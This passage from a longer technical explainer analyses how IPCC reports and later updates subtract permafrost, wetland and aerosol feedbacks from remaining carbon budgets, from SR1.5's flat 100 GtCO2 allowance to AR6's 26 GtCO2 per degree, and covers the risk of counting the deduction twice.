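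Schädel and colleagues give an upper limit for a warmer scenario, while Burke and colleagues count only emissions after the temperature has stabilised. Adding the two numbers would count permafrost twice, and averaging them would mix an upper limit with a central estimate. The estimates do make roughly 100 GtCO2 this century plausible, though that looks high for permafrost alone. With Burke's or Comyn-Platt's permafrost estimates, wetlands or other processes would have to supply at least half of the 100 GtCO2.

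Rogelj and colleagues rated the support for the allowance as "limited evidence, medium agreement" and expressed medium confidence in it overall. They described it as a reduction of the order of 100 GtCO2. Taken literally, that means about 30 to 300 GtCO2, a range that fits most of the evidence but excludes Lowe and Bernie's upper end.

They also expected feedbacks to reduce the budget further after 2100. According to the studies they cite, about 5% to 15% of the carbon in permafrost soils, or roughly 270 to 840 GtCO2, is vulnerable to release. Much of this material decays slowly, so emissions would continue long after 2100.

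### Beside the budget, not inside it

The headline budgets in SR1.5 were 580 GtCO2 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C and 420 GtCO2 for a two-thirds chance, both from the start of 2018. Neither includes the feedback deduction. That deduction, 100 GtCO2, appears two sentences later in the chapter's executive summary, as the amount by which budgets "applicable to 2100" would be lower.

Rogelj and colleagues separated the two for a physical reason. The headline budgets apply to peak warming and run until net CO2 emissions reach zero, around the middle of the century. Much of the carbon from permafrost would come later. Piers Forster, one of the chapter's authors, told McSweeney that thawing ground and wetlands would go on emitting after people had reached net zero, and that people would have to compensate for this to hold the temperature down. The deduction for peak warming alone should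 therefore be less than 100 GtCO2. SR1.5 gives no figure for that case, although some of the feedback emissions would come before the peak.

The table of budgets in SR1.5 covers 0.3°C to 1.2°C of warming beyond 2006–2015, and a single note beside it applies the same deduction of about 100 GtCO2 to every budget. For the smallest amount of warming, the budget for a two-thirds chance is only 80 GtCO2, so the deduction would make it negative. For the largest, the budget is 1,430 GtCO2 and the deduction removes only 7% of it. A feedback that grows with warming cannot reduce both budgets by the same amount. The flat figure makes sense only as a rounded estimate for the limits in the Paris Agreement, and even for 2°C it is a third lower than Lowe and Bernie's median.

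The share of the budget withheld depends heavily on the limit and the likelihood:

| Limit and chance of staying below it | Budget from 2018 (GtCO2) | After subtracting 100 | Share withheld | Share at Lowe and Bernie's upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, even chance | 580 | 480 | 17% | 60% |
| 1.5°C, two-thirds chance | 420 | 320 | 24% | 83% |
| 2°C, even chance | 1,500 | 1,400 | 7% | 33% |
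| 2°C, two-thirds chance | 1,170 | 1,070 | 9% | 43% |

If emissions fell in a straight line from their 2017 level of about 42 GtCO2 a year, subtracting 100 GtCO2 would bring the date of net zero forward by about five years. The deduction takes a larger share of the budget at a two-thirds chance only because that budget is smaller. Choosing a higher likelihood makes the rest of the calculation more cautious, but it doesn't mean assuming a stronger feedback.

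The deduction's share of the budget can also change when the feedback estimate stays the same. In the June draft, the 1.5°C budgets were 750 and 550 GtCO2, so the same 100 GtCO2 would have been 13% and 18% of them. The budgets fell mainly because Rogelj and colleagues switched to measuring past warming with air temperature everywhere, instead of using water temperature over the open ocean. This raised the estimate of past warming from 0.87°C to 0.97°C, which reduced the budget by almost twice as much as the feedback deduction did.

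### "Up to", "about" or "at least" 100

Three texts describe the 100 GtCO2 in incompatible ways. In SR1.5's summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line, the IPCC wrote that the feedbacks would reduce budgets by "up to" 100 GtCO2 this century and by more thereafter. In the underlying chapter, Rogelj and colleagues wrote "approximately" and "about". The Potsdam Institute put the reduction at "at least 100 GtCO2" in *What Counts for Our Climate*, its July 2019 press release on the paper in which Rogelj, Forster and colleagues set out the full budget equation.

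For a starting budget of 580 GtCO2, the wording of the deduction changes how to interpret the remaining 480. "Up to 100" makes 480 the smallest possible budget, and a government could subtract nothing and still claim to be within the range. "About 100" makes 480 the middle estimate, so the true budget could be larger or smaller. "At least 100" makes 480 the largest possible budget, so a careful user would plan for less.

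"About" best fits the evidence for this century, because 100 GtCO2 is Lowe and Bernie's median and close to Comyn-Platt's corrected result. "Up to" is hard to defend, because Lowe and Bernie's range extends to 350 GtCO2. "At least" is also a problem, because Burke and colleagues found a lower figure, about 20 GtCO2, for permafrost after stabilisation. If 100 GtCO2 is the right amount to 2100, "at least" would be accurate for a longer period, since emissions continue after that. But the press release gives no time limit, so readers could not tell which period "at least" referred to.

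SR1.5 also leaves some doubt about whether the 100 GtCO2 is a correction or an uncertainty. The table lists it under "Key Uncertainties and Variations", next to entries such as ±250 GtCO2 for past temperature, but gives it only a minus sign. Elsewhere in the chapter, Rogelj and colleagues use the same figure to cover uncertainty about delayed warming after emissions stop, which nobody had yet quantified for 1.5°C budgets. A user who treats the figure as a correction should subtract it from the central estimate, while one who treats it as an uncertainty might keep 580 GtCO2 as the central estimate and hold back 100 GtCO2 as a margin.

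### The case for publishing a rough number

The 100 GtCO2 allowance was a crude figure, rounded from one simple calculation and supported by studies that covered different processes and periods. But omitting it would have meant assuming that these feedbacks had no effect, whereas every estimate that SR1.5 cites for permafrost and wetlands reduces the budget. AR5 had in effect made that assumption, and its readers had no way of seeing it.

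A separate number is also easier to revise. In the Potsdam Institute release, Rogelj expected every term in the budget equation to change as the science progressed, some up and some down. He argued that explicit updates let scientists communicate these changes openly. The deduction was also partly a stopgap until models included the missing feedbacks. Chris Jones of the UK's Met Office told McSweeney that modellers would soon add the wetland scheme from Comyn-Platt's study to the British Earth system model, and the permafrost scheme later.

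A reader who sees 580 minus 100 may not realise that the 100 could be 20 or 350. The supporting evidence was one-sided, because Rogelj and colleagues checked the total only against studies of individual processes that add warming. Cooling feedbacks, such as an increase in reflective natural aerosols, would shrink the deduction, but studies of permafrost and wetlands could not show by how much.

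## The 2021 deduction per degree of warming

In AR6, the IPCC replaced the flat allowance of about 100 GtCO2 with a deduction of 26 GtCO2 (standard deviation 97 GtCO2) per degree of further warming. The deduction is therefore larger for a 2°C limit than for 1.5°C. The published budgets include this deduction, whereas the IPCC reported the 2018 allowance separately because, according to Rogelj, it was "a crude estimate".

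The new rate is a small difference between two larger amounts. The warming feedbacks it includes would reduce the budget by about 106 GtCO2 per degree, and the cooling feedbacks would increase it by about 80 GtCO2 per degree. To calculate these amounts, the IPCC estimated the strength of each feedback, removed those that another term of the budget equation already covers, and converted the rest into amounts of carbon.

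### Which feedbacks belong in the deduction

The IPCC writes the strength of a feedback, in watts per square metre (W/m²) per degree of warming, as α. If the feedback works through some quantity x, such as the amount of methane in the air, α has two factors:

α = (change in energy balance per unit of x) × (change in x per degree of warming)

With wetland methane, for example, researchers estimate how much emissions rise with each degree of warming. They then use a simple model of the atmosphere to convert the extra emissions into a higher concentration, and standard equations to convert that into heating.

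For permafrost, wetlands and nitrous oxide, the IPCC took the plain average of published estimates, without judging how likely each was to be right. It used eight studies for permafrost CO2, four for permafrost methane, five for wetland methane and three for ocean nitrous oxide. The ranges come from the same estimates, so they mainly measure how much the published studies disagree. For aerosols and atmospheric chemistry, the IPCC took a value from another chapter of AR6.

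The budget equation has three places where a feedback can go:

| Feedback | α (W/m² per °C) | Term that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra carbon uptake by land and ocean as CO2 rises | −1.46 | TCRE |
| Carbon loss from land and ocean as the climate warms | 0.24 | TCRE |
| CO2 from permafrost | 0.09 | Feedback deduction |
| Natural methane and nitrous oxide, including permafrost methane | 0.05 | Feedback deduction |
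| Changes in ozone and in the lifetime of methane | about −0.09 | Non-CO2 warming |
| Other effects of aerosols and chemistry | about −0.11 | Feedback deduction |
| CO2 from fire | 0.01 to 0.06 | No separate allowance |

The IPCC gives a single value of −0.20 for aerosols and chemistry. The split into −0.09 and −0.11 follows from its carbon totals, as shown below.

The strongest feedback by far is the carbon uptake caused by higher CO2, which cools the planet. Warming weakens that uptake, reducing the carbon held by the land and ocean by about 50 PgC per degree, nearly three times the 18 PgC from permafrost. The deduction should exclude both the uptake and its weakening, because the models and observations behind TCRE already include them. The IPCC's summary for policymakers confirms that the budgets also account for how uptake changes once atmospheric CO2 stabilises or falls.

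The deduction excludes ozone and methane lifetime for a similar reason. The IPCC calculated future non-CO2 warming with the emulator MAGICC, in which ozone concentration and methane lifetime change as the climate warms. The resulting temperatures already include the cooling from both changes, so including it in the deduction would count it twice and make the budget too large.

### Converting heating into carbon

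Remaining carbon budgets are measured in tonnes, so deductions from them must be too. Permafrost CO2 is already in tonnes, but the effects of methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols are expressed in W/m². The IPCC converted these effects to tonnes by reversing a linear method that Gregory and colleagues published in 2009.

In the forward direction, the method converts carbon loss into heating. Permafrost releases 18 PgC of CO2 per degree, which corresponds to an α of 0.09 W/m², or about 0.005 W/m² per PgC. The ratio for carbon loss from land and ocean is almost the same, at 0.24 W/m² for 50 PgC, or 0.0048 W/m² per PgC.

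In reverse, the ratio shows how much carbon would cause a given amount of heating:

Carbon equivalent per degree = α ÷ 0.005

The feedbacks from methane, nitrous oxide, aerosols and chemistry have a combined α of −0.15 W/m². Dividing by 0.005 gives −30, so their cooling equals the effect of removing 30 PgC from the air for each degree of warming. The IPCC gives the same central value, with a standard deviation of 27 PgC, or 111 ± 98 GtCO2. On their own, these feedbacks would enlarge the budget.

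That total combines a warming part and a cooling part. Natural methane and nitrous oxide have an α of 0.05 W/m², which the IPCC converts to a deduction of 11 PgC per degree. (Dividing the rounded 0.05 by 0.005 gives 10.) Since the total adds 30 PgC to the budget, aerosols and chemistry must add about 41 PgC.

The conversion assumes a fixed amount of heating per tonne of carbon, although this amount falls as CO2 builds up in the air. It also treats substances with very different lifetimes as interchangeable. Most aerosols leave the air within days or weeks, so their cooling lasts only as long as the warmer climate keeps producing them, while CO2 goes on heating the planet for centuries after its release. The conversion holds for a given level of warming, but if the planet later cooled, the aerosol cooling and the CO2 heating would not fade together.

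### Why permafrost alone exceeds the total

The non-CO2 feedbacks add 30 PgC per degree to the budget and permafrost CO2 subtracts 18 PgC, which leaves a gain of 12 PgC. The IPCC's final figure, without ozone and methane lifetime, is a loss of 7 PgC. Those two cooling effects must therefore be worth about 19 PgC per degree, and the other aerosol and chemistry effects about 22 PgC. The deduction then breaks down as follows:

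| Feedback | Effect on the budget per °C (PgC) | Effect on the budget per °C (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from permafrost | −18 | −66 |
| Methane from permafrost | −3 | −10 |
| Methane from wetlands, and nitrous oxide | −8 | −30 |
| Other effects of aerosols and chemistry | +22 | +80 |
| **Total** | **−7** | **−26** |

The total deduction is 26 GtCO2 per degree of warming. Permafrost emissions account for about 77 GtCO2 per degree, three times that total, and are counted in full. Cooling from aerosols and chemistry, at about 80 GtCO2 per degree, is just large enough to offset them, so the net deduction equals most of the effect of wetland methane and nitrous oxide. Its small size therefore does not mean that the IPCC expects little carbon from thawing ground.

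A reader reproducing the sum from the chapter can go wrong in two places. The IPCC's permafrost total of 21 PgC includes methane that is also part of the 11 PgC for natural methane and nitrous oxide, so adding the two figures counts that methane twice. The section on combined feedbacks also misprints the unit of the final result, giving 26 ± 97 PgC per degree instead of GtCO2 per degree, which would make the deduction almost four times as large. The chapter's section on carbon budgets has the correct unit.

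Moving ozone and methane lifetime to the non-CO2 term changes the sign of the deduction. The remaining feedbacks subtract 26 GtCO2 per degree from the budget, but would add about 44 if these two were included. The budget should be about the same either way, because the emulator still includes their cooling effect. That cooling adds about 30 GtCO2 to the budget for the 1.5°C limit, equivalent to lowering future non-CO2 warming by a little over 0.01°C. But the deduction alone is a poor guide to whether unrepresented feedbacks warm or cool the planet overall.

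It makes sense to add up warming and cooling feedbacks because the budget depends on their combined effect. Counting only the warming ones would make the central estimate of the budget too low. However, the evidence for the cooling feedbacks is weaker. Scientists are confident that thawing permafrost adds carbon to the air, but the cooling from aerosols and chemistry could be twice as strong as the central value or absent.

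The deduction is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is also very sensitive to errors in either one. It would rise from 26 to 46 GtCO2 per degree if the remaining aerosol and chemistry effects were a quarter weaker, and fall to zero if they were a third stronger. Without those effects, it would be about 106 GtCO2 per degree, or 46 GtCO2 for the 1.5°C limit and 99 GtCO2 for 2°C.

### The completed budget

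The deduction is the rate multiplied by the warming between 2010–2019 and the limit. For 1.5°C that is 26 × 0.43, or about 11 GtCO2, and for 2°C it is 26 × 0.93, or about 24 GtCO2. The calculation includes all the remaining warming, even the part that gases other than CO2 will cause, because permafrost thaws the same way whichever gas causes the warming.

With this last step, the calculation from the first section is complete:

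| Step | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Warming left after 2010–2019 | 0.43°C | 0.93°C |
| Minus future non-CO2 warming | about 0.1°C | about 0.2°C |
| Minus zero emissions commitment | 0°C | 0°C |
| Warming left for CO2 | about 0.33°C | about 0.73°C |
| Divided by TCRE (0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | about 730 GtCO2 | about 1,620 GtCO2 |
| Minus CO2 emitted from 2015 to 2019 | 210 GtCO2 | 210 GtCO2 |
| Minus feedback deduction | 11 GtCO2 | 24 GtCO2 |
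| Budget from January 2020 | about 510 GtCO2 | about 1,390 GtCO2 |
| Published budget | 500 GtCO2 | 1,350 GtCO2 |

As in the earlier calculation, rounding explains the differences in the last two rows. For 2°C, the published figure fits non-CO2 warming of about 0.22°C. The IPCC also rounds the deduction in its comparison with earlier reports, where it says the feedbacks lower the median budgets for the two limits by "about 10 to 20 GtCO2, respectively". This matches 11 and 24 rounded to the nearest ten.

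At the emission rate of about 40 GtCO2 a year, the deduction equals a little over three months of emissions for 1.5°C and seven months for 2°C, or about 2% of the budget in both cases. Across the IPCC's table, the deduction rises from 6 GtCO2 for the lowest limit, 1.3°C, to 35 GtCO2 for the highest, 2.4°C, while the budget for a 50% chance of staying within the limit rises from 150 to 2,050 GtCO2.

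The feedback deduction has little effect on the gap between the two Paris budgets compared with the other terms. If CO2 were the only cause of warming, an extra half a degree would allow about 1,110 GtCO2 more, but the published budget grows by only 850 GtCO2. Extra warming from other gases accounts for nearly all of this shortfall of about 260 GtCO2, and the feedback deduction accounts for 13 GtCO2.

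### What the spread does to the likelihoods

The standard deviation also scales with warming. It is 97 × 0.43, or about 42 GtCO2, for the 1.5°C limit, and about 90 GtCO2 for 2°C. Within one standard deviation of the central value, the adjustment ranges from a deduction of 53 GtCO2 to a gain of 31 GtCO2 for 1.5°C, and from a deduction of 114 GtCO2 to a gain of 66 GtCO2 for 2°C.

If the uncertainty is normally distributed, there is about a 40% chance that these feedbacks enlarge the budget. The IPCC's description of them as "identified additional amplifying factors" suits permafrost and wetlands, but it fits the total poorly because the total also includes a large and uncertain cooling effect.

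Most of the spread comes from the cooling effect of aerosols and chemistry, whose range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 26 PgC per degree, compared with 12 PgC for permafrost. If scientists knew the permafrost feedback exactly and the uncertainties were independent, the spread of the total would shrink only from 27 to about 24 PgC. Better measurements of Arctic soils could change the central value a great deal but leave the deduction almost as uncertain.

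AR6's likelihood levels appear to include this spread, although its text is not uniform on the point. According to the note in the summary for policymakers, the levels reflect uncertainty in both TCRE and the additional feedbacks. In the underlying chapter, the heading of the budget table mentions only "Percentiles of TCRE", but a note to the table gives the 7 ± 27 PgC and states that the estimates include the feedbacks. The IPCC then describes the results as using best estimates for everything except TCRE and Earth system feedbacks, whose uncertainties it keeps. The table heading is therefore best read as shorthand.

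The published budgets cannot settle the matter, because the feedback spread barely changes them. The 1.5°C budget is 500 GtCO2 for an even chance and 300 GtCO2 for an 83% chance. The shortfall of 200 GtCO2 is roughly one standard deviation, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that TCRE is higher than expected. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

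√(200² + 42²) ≈ 204 GtCO2

Including the feedbacks thus lowers the 83% budget by about 4 GtCO2, from 300 to 296. The calculation is approximate because dividing by TCRE produces a skewed distribution, but rounding to the nearest 50 GtCO2 would hide any effect of this size. The change is smaller for the 67% budget. For 2°C, where the shortfall is 450 GtCO2 and the spread is 90 GtCO2, the same calculation gives a reduction of about 9 GtCO2.

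The effect is so small because, even if TCRE is unusually high, the feedbacks will usually be near their central value. Lowering the 83% budget for 1.5°C by 50 GtCO2 would require the feedbacks to have a standard deviation of about 150 GtCO2, more than three times AR6's figure.

The strength of the feedbacks is only assumed to be independent of TCRE. If strong feedbacks always went with a high TCRE, the two shortfalls would add up and the 83% budget would fall by about 40 GtCO2, ten times as much as if they were independent. The actual reduction could be anywhere between these two cases, or the shortfalls could partly cancel. The IPCC calls the feedbacks in the deduction independent but warns that the uncertainties in the budget as a whole are not all independent of each other.

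Planning for 300 GtCO2 instead of 500 GtCO2 still protects against strong feedbacks. If TCRE is at its central value, the 200 GtCO2 difference would cover a feedback error of more than four standard deviations. But the IPCC did not set that amount aside for feedbacks, and a high TCRE could use it up. The feedback spread of 42 GtCO2 is also small compared with the ±550 GtCO2 that the IPCC lists for uncertainty in warming to date.

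### Low confidence and reviewers' objections

The IPCC has low confidence in the size of the feedbacks. Estimates for some vary widely because models treat them differently and scientists understand the processes poorly. Other known feedbacks had too little evidence for any estimate, so the standard deviation cannot include them. The IPCC still has medium confidence in the budgets for this century, because the evidence for TCRE and past warming is much stronger and the deduction is a small part of the total. It has very low confidence in the budgets for keeping the climate stable after 2100, partly because of the feedbacks.

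Reviewers raised several problems with the method before publication. The IPCC invites experts and governments to comment on its drafts, and its *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* includes the authors' answers.

Pierre Friedlingstein, a carbon-cycle scientist, made the most fundamental criticism. He wrote that the budget section read like a summary of the 2018 method, that it neglected other published estimates, and that Rogelj's role as lead author of the section could look like a conflict of interest. He argued that if the IPCC relied on one method, its confidence should be low. The authors replied that the whole team supported the section and that the framework drew on several lines of evidence for each term. They agreed to explain this more clearly but kept the framework.

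Their reply is convincing for TCRE, which many kinds of study have estimated, but weaker for the feedback deduction. Several studies support most of the individual feedbacks, but the total depends on one conversion method and on one combined value for aerosols and chemistry. The IPCC eventually gave the deduction the low confidence that Friedlingstein had asked for.

Chris Jones of the Met Office pointed out that the framework assumes a process is either in the models or missing from them, when in practice some models include it and others do not. His example was the nitrogen cycle on land, which limits how much extra carbon plants can store. About half of the models included it, and it made a large difference to their TCRE. The IPCC accepted the comment and made the wording more specific, but it did not change the equation, which cannot make a partial deduction for a feedback that only some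 models simulate.

Philippe Waldteufel, a French reviewer, suggested publishing two ranges for TCRE, one with permafrost and one without, which would have shown readers directly how much permafrost matters. The authors declined because they knew of only two studies that had explicitly examined its effect on TCRE. They added that permafrost responds so slowly that it matters more for the zero emissions commitment. That argument is physically reasonable, but it fits poorly with the final method, in which the deduction depends on the amount of warming and not on how long it lasts.

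Reviewers disagreed about permafrost. A group of early-career scientists wanted the chapter to say that its estimates might be too low because they left out abrupt thaw. The authors declined, saying the section already dealt with it. Nancy Hamzawi of Canada urged caution about the main modelling study of abrupt thaw, which depends on uncertain maps of ground ice, and the authors added a note about the study's assumptions. Euan Nisbet, a British methane specialist, called the discussion of permafrost methane "prejudiced" because measured Arctic emissions were small and soil microbes consume much of the methane from thawing ground. The authors rejected that description and replied that even their upper limits did not lead to catastrophic consequences.

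One review comment suggests that the deduction changed a lot late in the process. Haroon Kheshgi asked why the even-chance budget for 2°C had dropped from 1,500 GtCO2 in SR1.5 to 1,140 GtCO2 in the draft. He noted that the later start date and "135 Gt from feedbacks" explained only part of the drop. The authors referred him to a box on how the budgets had changed since AR5. In the published report, the budget is 1,350 GtCO2 and the deduction is about 24 GtCO2. If Kheshgi read the draft correctly, the deduction for 2°C shrank by about 110 GtCO2 between the draft and the final version, which would account for roughly half of the rise in the budget.

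## How the deduction changed between reports and how people used it

The deduction for the 1.5°C limit fell from about 100 GtCO2 in 2018 to about 11 GtCO2 in 2021, and is now 7 GtCO2. The drop to 11 came with a new assessment of the feedbacks, but since then the deduction has shrunk only because the planet has moved closer to the limit. Lamboll and colleagues kept AR6's rate of 26 GtCO2 per degree when they recalculated the budgets in 2023. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), the fourth annual update to apply AR6's methods to new data, uses the same rate.

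| | AR5 (2013–14) | SR1.5 (2018) | AR6 (2021) | 2023 recalculation | 2026 annual update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction for 1.5°C (GtCO2) | None | About 100 | 11 ± 42 | 11 ± 42 | 7 |
| Form | – | Flat | 26 ± 97 per °C of further warming | AR6's rate | AR6's rate |
| Processes covered | – | Mainly permafrost and wetlands | Permafrost, wetland methane, nitrous oxide, some aerosol and chemistry effects | As AR6 | As AR6 |
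| Inside the headline budget? | – | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated confidence in the deduction | – | Medium | Low | No rating | No rating |
| 1.5°C budget (GtCO2) | 400 from 2011 | 580 from 2018 | 500 from 2020 | 250 from 2023 | 130 from 2026 |
| Deduction as a share of the budget | 0% | 17% | 2% | 4% | 5% |

The budgets are for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, except AR5's, which is for a two-thirds chance. Each share is the deduction as a percentage of the budget before subtraction. Since 2021 the deduction has shrunk by about a third in tonnes but more than doubled as a share of the budget, because the budget has shrunk much faster.

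The IPCC's stated confidence fell from medium in SR1.5 to low in AR6, even though AR6 covered more processes and drew on newer studies. The ratings apply to different claims, since the medium rating was for an order of magnitude and the low rating was for the "exact magnitude" of the feedbacks.

### Why 100 became 11

The IPCC attributes the revision to new evidence and a wider range of feedbacks, without saying how much each contributed. The component values in AR6 allow a partial breakdown for the 1.5°C limit:

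| Step | Change (GtCO2) | Deduction (GtCO2) |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance in SR1.5 | | 100 |
| Use AR6's warming feedbacks over the remaining 0.43°C | −54 | 46 |
| Add all the aerosol and chemistry feedbacks, which cool | −65 | −19 |
| Move ozone and methane lifetime to the non-CO2 term | +30 | 11 |

Cooling processes are the largest identifiable cause of the change. SR1.5's allowance rested on studies of processes that mostly add warming. The IPCC later counted aerosols and atmospheric chemistry as well, which would have turned the deduction into an addition of 19 GtCO2 to the budget.

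Moving ozone and methane lifetime to another term then raised the deduction by 30 GtCO2, because both cool the planet. The cooling that stayed in the deduction therefore accounts for about 35 of the 89 GtCO2 fall.

The other 54 GtCO2 comes from two changes the IPCC made: it scaled the deduction to the warming still to come, and it revised its estimates of the warming feedbacks. How much each change contributed depends on how much warming the flat 100 GtCO2 was meant to cover, which SR1.5 does not specify.

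If SR1.5's deduction of 100 GtCO2 covered only the 0.53°C between the 2006–2015 average and the 1.5°C limit, the implied rate is 189 GtCO2 per degree, compared with 106 for AR6's warming feedbacks. Having 0.1°C less warming to go would then explain 19 GtCO2 of the fall in the deduction between the two reports, and the lower rate would explain 35 GtCO2. If the deduction instead covered all 1.5°C of warming since pre-industrial times, the implied rate is only 67 GtCO2 per degree. Counting only future warming would then reduce the deduction by 71 GtCO2, and AR6's higher rate for the warming feedbacks would add back 17 GtCO2.

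The median estimate from Lowe and Bernie, on which the allowance was based, is 1.5 times as large for 2°C as for 1.5°C. Total warming is 1.33 times as large for the higher limit and further warming was 1.94 times as large, so the estimates are proportional to neither. The effect of scaling therefore cannot be separated from the effect of new evidence.

Estimates of warming feedbacks seem to differ more for wetlands than for permafrost. At AR6's rates, permafrost takes 33 GtCO2 off the 1.5°C budget, and wetland methane and nitrous oxide together take off 13. The permafrost figure is within the range that Comyn-Platt and colleagues found in 2018, but their wetland estimate of 44 to 139 GtCO2 was at least three times AR6's combined figure for wetlands and nitrous oxide. Part of that gap may arise because they simulated the resulting loss of carbon uptake, while the IPCC used a fixed conversion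 ratio.

SR1.5's deduction applied to emissions up to 2100, and the IPCC also presents the AR6 budgets as limits on warming over the 21st century, so the period covered does not explain the fall in the deduction.

### The 2023 recalculation

Lamboll and colleagues arrived at a budget half the size of AR6's: 247 GtCO2 from January 2023, against an unrounded 494 from January 2020. The changes, in the order in which they made them, were:

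| Change | Effect on the 1.5°C budget (GtCO2) |
|---|---|
| New version of the MAGICC emulator | −112 |
| New scenario database | −10 |
| Emissions since AR6's start date | −117 |
| Results from a second emulator, FaIR | +59 |
| Curved rather than straight fit for non-CO2 warming | −19 |
| Non-CO2 warming taken at peak temperature, not at net zero | −37 |
| Permafrost switched on in MAGICC | −11 |
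| Different averaging years for non-CO2 warming | −1 |

The new version of MAGICC used revised figures for past aerosol emissions. That revision alone, equivalent to roughly 0.05°C, cut the budget by ten times as much as the feedback deduction did.

Permafrost appears in the table because MAGICC has an optional module that simulates thaw. In this calculation the module affects only the estimate of non-CO2 warming, and the feedback deduction still covers permafrost's effect on the warming from each tonne of CO2. Switching the module on reduced the budget by as much as the whole deduction, although the effect was only 3 GtCO2 when Lamboll and colleagues tested it on its own. The module and the deduction may overlap slightly because AR6's rate already includes methane from permafrost, but that methane accounts for only about 4 GtCO2 at the 1.5°C limit.

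They did not test alternative feedback rates because they judged the impact to be small for limits below 2.5°C. That is reasonable for a central value of 11 GtCO2. But without the aerosol cooling, the deduction would be about 35 GtCO2 larger, a bigger change than those from several assumptions they did test, such as a different shape for the TCRE distribution (22 GtCO2) or the older scenario database (3 GtCO2). Their likelihoods do include the feedback spread.

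### The budget from January 2026

Forster and colleagues estimate that people can emit 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At the 2025 emission rate of 42 GtCO2 a year, that would last a little more than three years. Their calculation has the same form as AR6's:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Warming limit | 1.5°C |
| Minus human-caused warming in 2016–2025 | 1.24°C |
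| Minus future non-CO2 warming | 0.10°C |
| Warming left for CO2 | 0.16°C |
| Divided by TCRE (0.45°C per 1,000 GtCO2) | about 360 GtCO2 |
| Minus CO2 emitted from the middle to the end of 2016–2025 | 213 GtCO2 |
| Minus feedback deduction | 7 GtCO2 |
| Budget from January 2026 | about 140 GtCO2 (published as 130) |

The 7 GtCO2 matches AR6's rate multiplied by 0.26°C, the gap between the 1.5°C limit and average warming in 2016–2025. Human-caused warming in 2025 was 1.37°C, and using the remaining 0.13°C instead would give a deduction of about 3 GtCO2. That would be inconsistent with the 360 GtCO2 budget, which counts from the middle of the decade, around the start of 2021, and so has to cover the carbon that feedbacks have released since then as well as future releases. The choice changes the budget by about a month of emissions.

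The 2026 budget is about 370 GtCO2 smaller than AR6's. Forster and colleagues attribute around 250 GtCO2 of this to emissions from 2020 to 2025 and around 100 to updated models of non-CO2 warming, in which a decline in cooling aerosols has a larger effect. The new scenario database accounts for about 10, and higher estimates of past warming for a few tens. The feedback deduction shrank slightly, which added about 4 GtCO2 to the budget.

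The budget also assumes that between 2020 and 2050 methane emissions fall by about 50%, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Depending on how those cuts turn out, the budget could be about 200 GtCO2 higher or lower. At the low end, nothing would be left, whatever the size of the feedback deduction.

For a 90% chance of staying below 1.5°C, the budget is only 10 GtCO2, so the 7 GtCO2 deduction has removed about 40% of what would otherwise remain. For an 83% chance the budget is 30 GtCO2, but applying AR6's uncertainty about the feedbacks to 0.26°C of warming gives a standard deviation of about 25 GtCO2, nearly as large as the budget. Forster and colleagues base their likelihoods on TCRE alone, which leaves this uncertainty out. They warn that budgets for low limits and high likelihoods become negative when the calculation includes uncertainty about the feedbacks, the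 zero emissions commitment and non-CO2 gases. A negative budget means that past emissions have already committed the world to passing the limit, and that people would have to remove CO2 to bring the temperature back down.

The Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions and natural carbon sinks, gives a larger budget for the same date in its 2025 edition:

| Limit | Forster and colleagues (GtCO2) | Global Carbon Project (GtCO2) | Difference |
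|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 130 | 170 | 40 |
| 1.7°C | 500 | 525 | 25 |
| 2°C | 1,050 | 1,055 | 5 |

The gap at 1.5°C is almost six times the feedback deduction, but a difference of less than 0.02°C in the estimate of past warming could produce it. The two calculations must differ in something other than that estimate, because changing it would shift all three budgets by the same amount.

### Subtracting twice, or not at all

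The published 1.5°C budget barely changed when the deduction shrank, because the headline figure in SR1.5 did not include it. SR1.5's 580 GtCO2 from 2018, minus about 85 GtCO2 emitted over the next two years, leaves 495 GtCO2 from 2020, compared with 500 GtCO2 in AR6. On a like-for-like basis, the IPCC found no change in the median budget for 1.5°C and a reduction of about 60 GtCO2 for 2°C.

Readers who had followed SR1.5's note and subtracted the allowance saw the budget rise from 395 to 500 GtCO2, or by more than a quarter. For a two-thirds chance, it rose from 235 to 400 GtCO2, partly because AR6 also had a narrower range for TCRE. A government that had planned for 235 GtCO2 could have concluded that the science had become much more favourable, when most of the increase came from a smaller feedback deduction.

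*Carbon budgets where are we now*, from Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies what climate limits mean for fossil fuel companies, does not subtract the allowance. It gives a budget of 495 GtCO2 from 2020 for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which is SR1.5's headline budget minus two years of emissions. Its percentages imply a 2°C budget of about 1,410 GtCO2, which fits the same method. These figures are defensible as budgets up to net zero, but they are too high for the period to 2100.

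Carbon Tracker also says that SR1.5's budgets were larger than AR5's partly because SR1.5 treated feedbacks separately. That cannot explain the increase, because AR5's budgets included no allowance for feedbacks that SR1.5 could have removed. The mistake is understandable, since a reader who sees feedbacks listed separately in one report may well assume that earlier reports had included them.

By 2019, budget estimates had caused enough confusion that researchers in the European CONSTRAIN project tried to reconcile them. In Climate Analytics' *ZERO IN on the remaining carbon budget and decadal warming rates*, they built on SR1.5's method to offer a single best estimate, and warned policymakers that any carbon budget combines science with value judgements. Anyone producing a single number from SR1.5 had to decide whether to subtract the 100 GtCO2 for missing feedbacks.

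With later budgets, the danger is subtracting the allowance a second time. The table shows what happens when someone takes 100 GtCO2 off each budget:

| Budget (GtCO2) | Feedbacks already deducted? | Even chance | Minus 100 | Two-thirds chance | Minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR1.5, moved to January 2020 | No | 495 | 395 | 335 | 235 |
| AR6, from January 2020 | Yes | 500 | 400 | 400 | 300 |
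| 2026 update, from January 2026 | Yes | 130 | 30 | 80 | −20 |

For SR1.5, the figures after subtraction are the right ones for a budget to 2100. For the two later budgets, subtracting 100 GtCO2 counts the feedbacks twice. This error matters more as the budget shrinks. For a 50% chance, it removes a fifth of the AR6 budget but more than three quarters of the 2026 one, leaving less than nine months of emissions. For a two-thirds chance, a reader would wrongly conclude that the 2026 budget was already gone.

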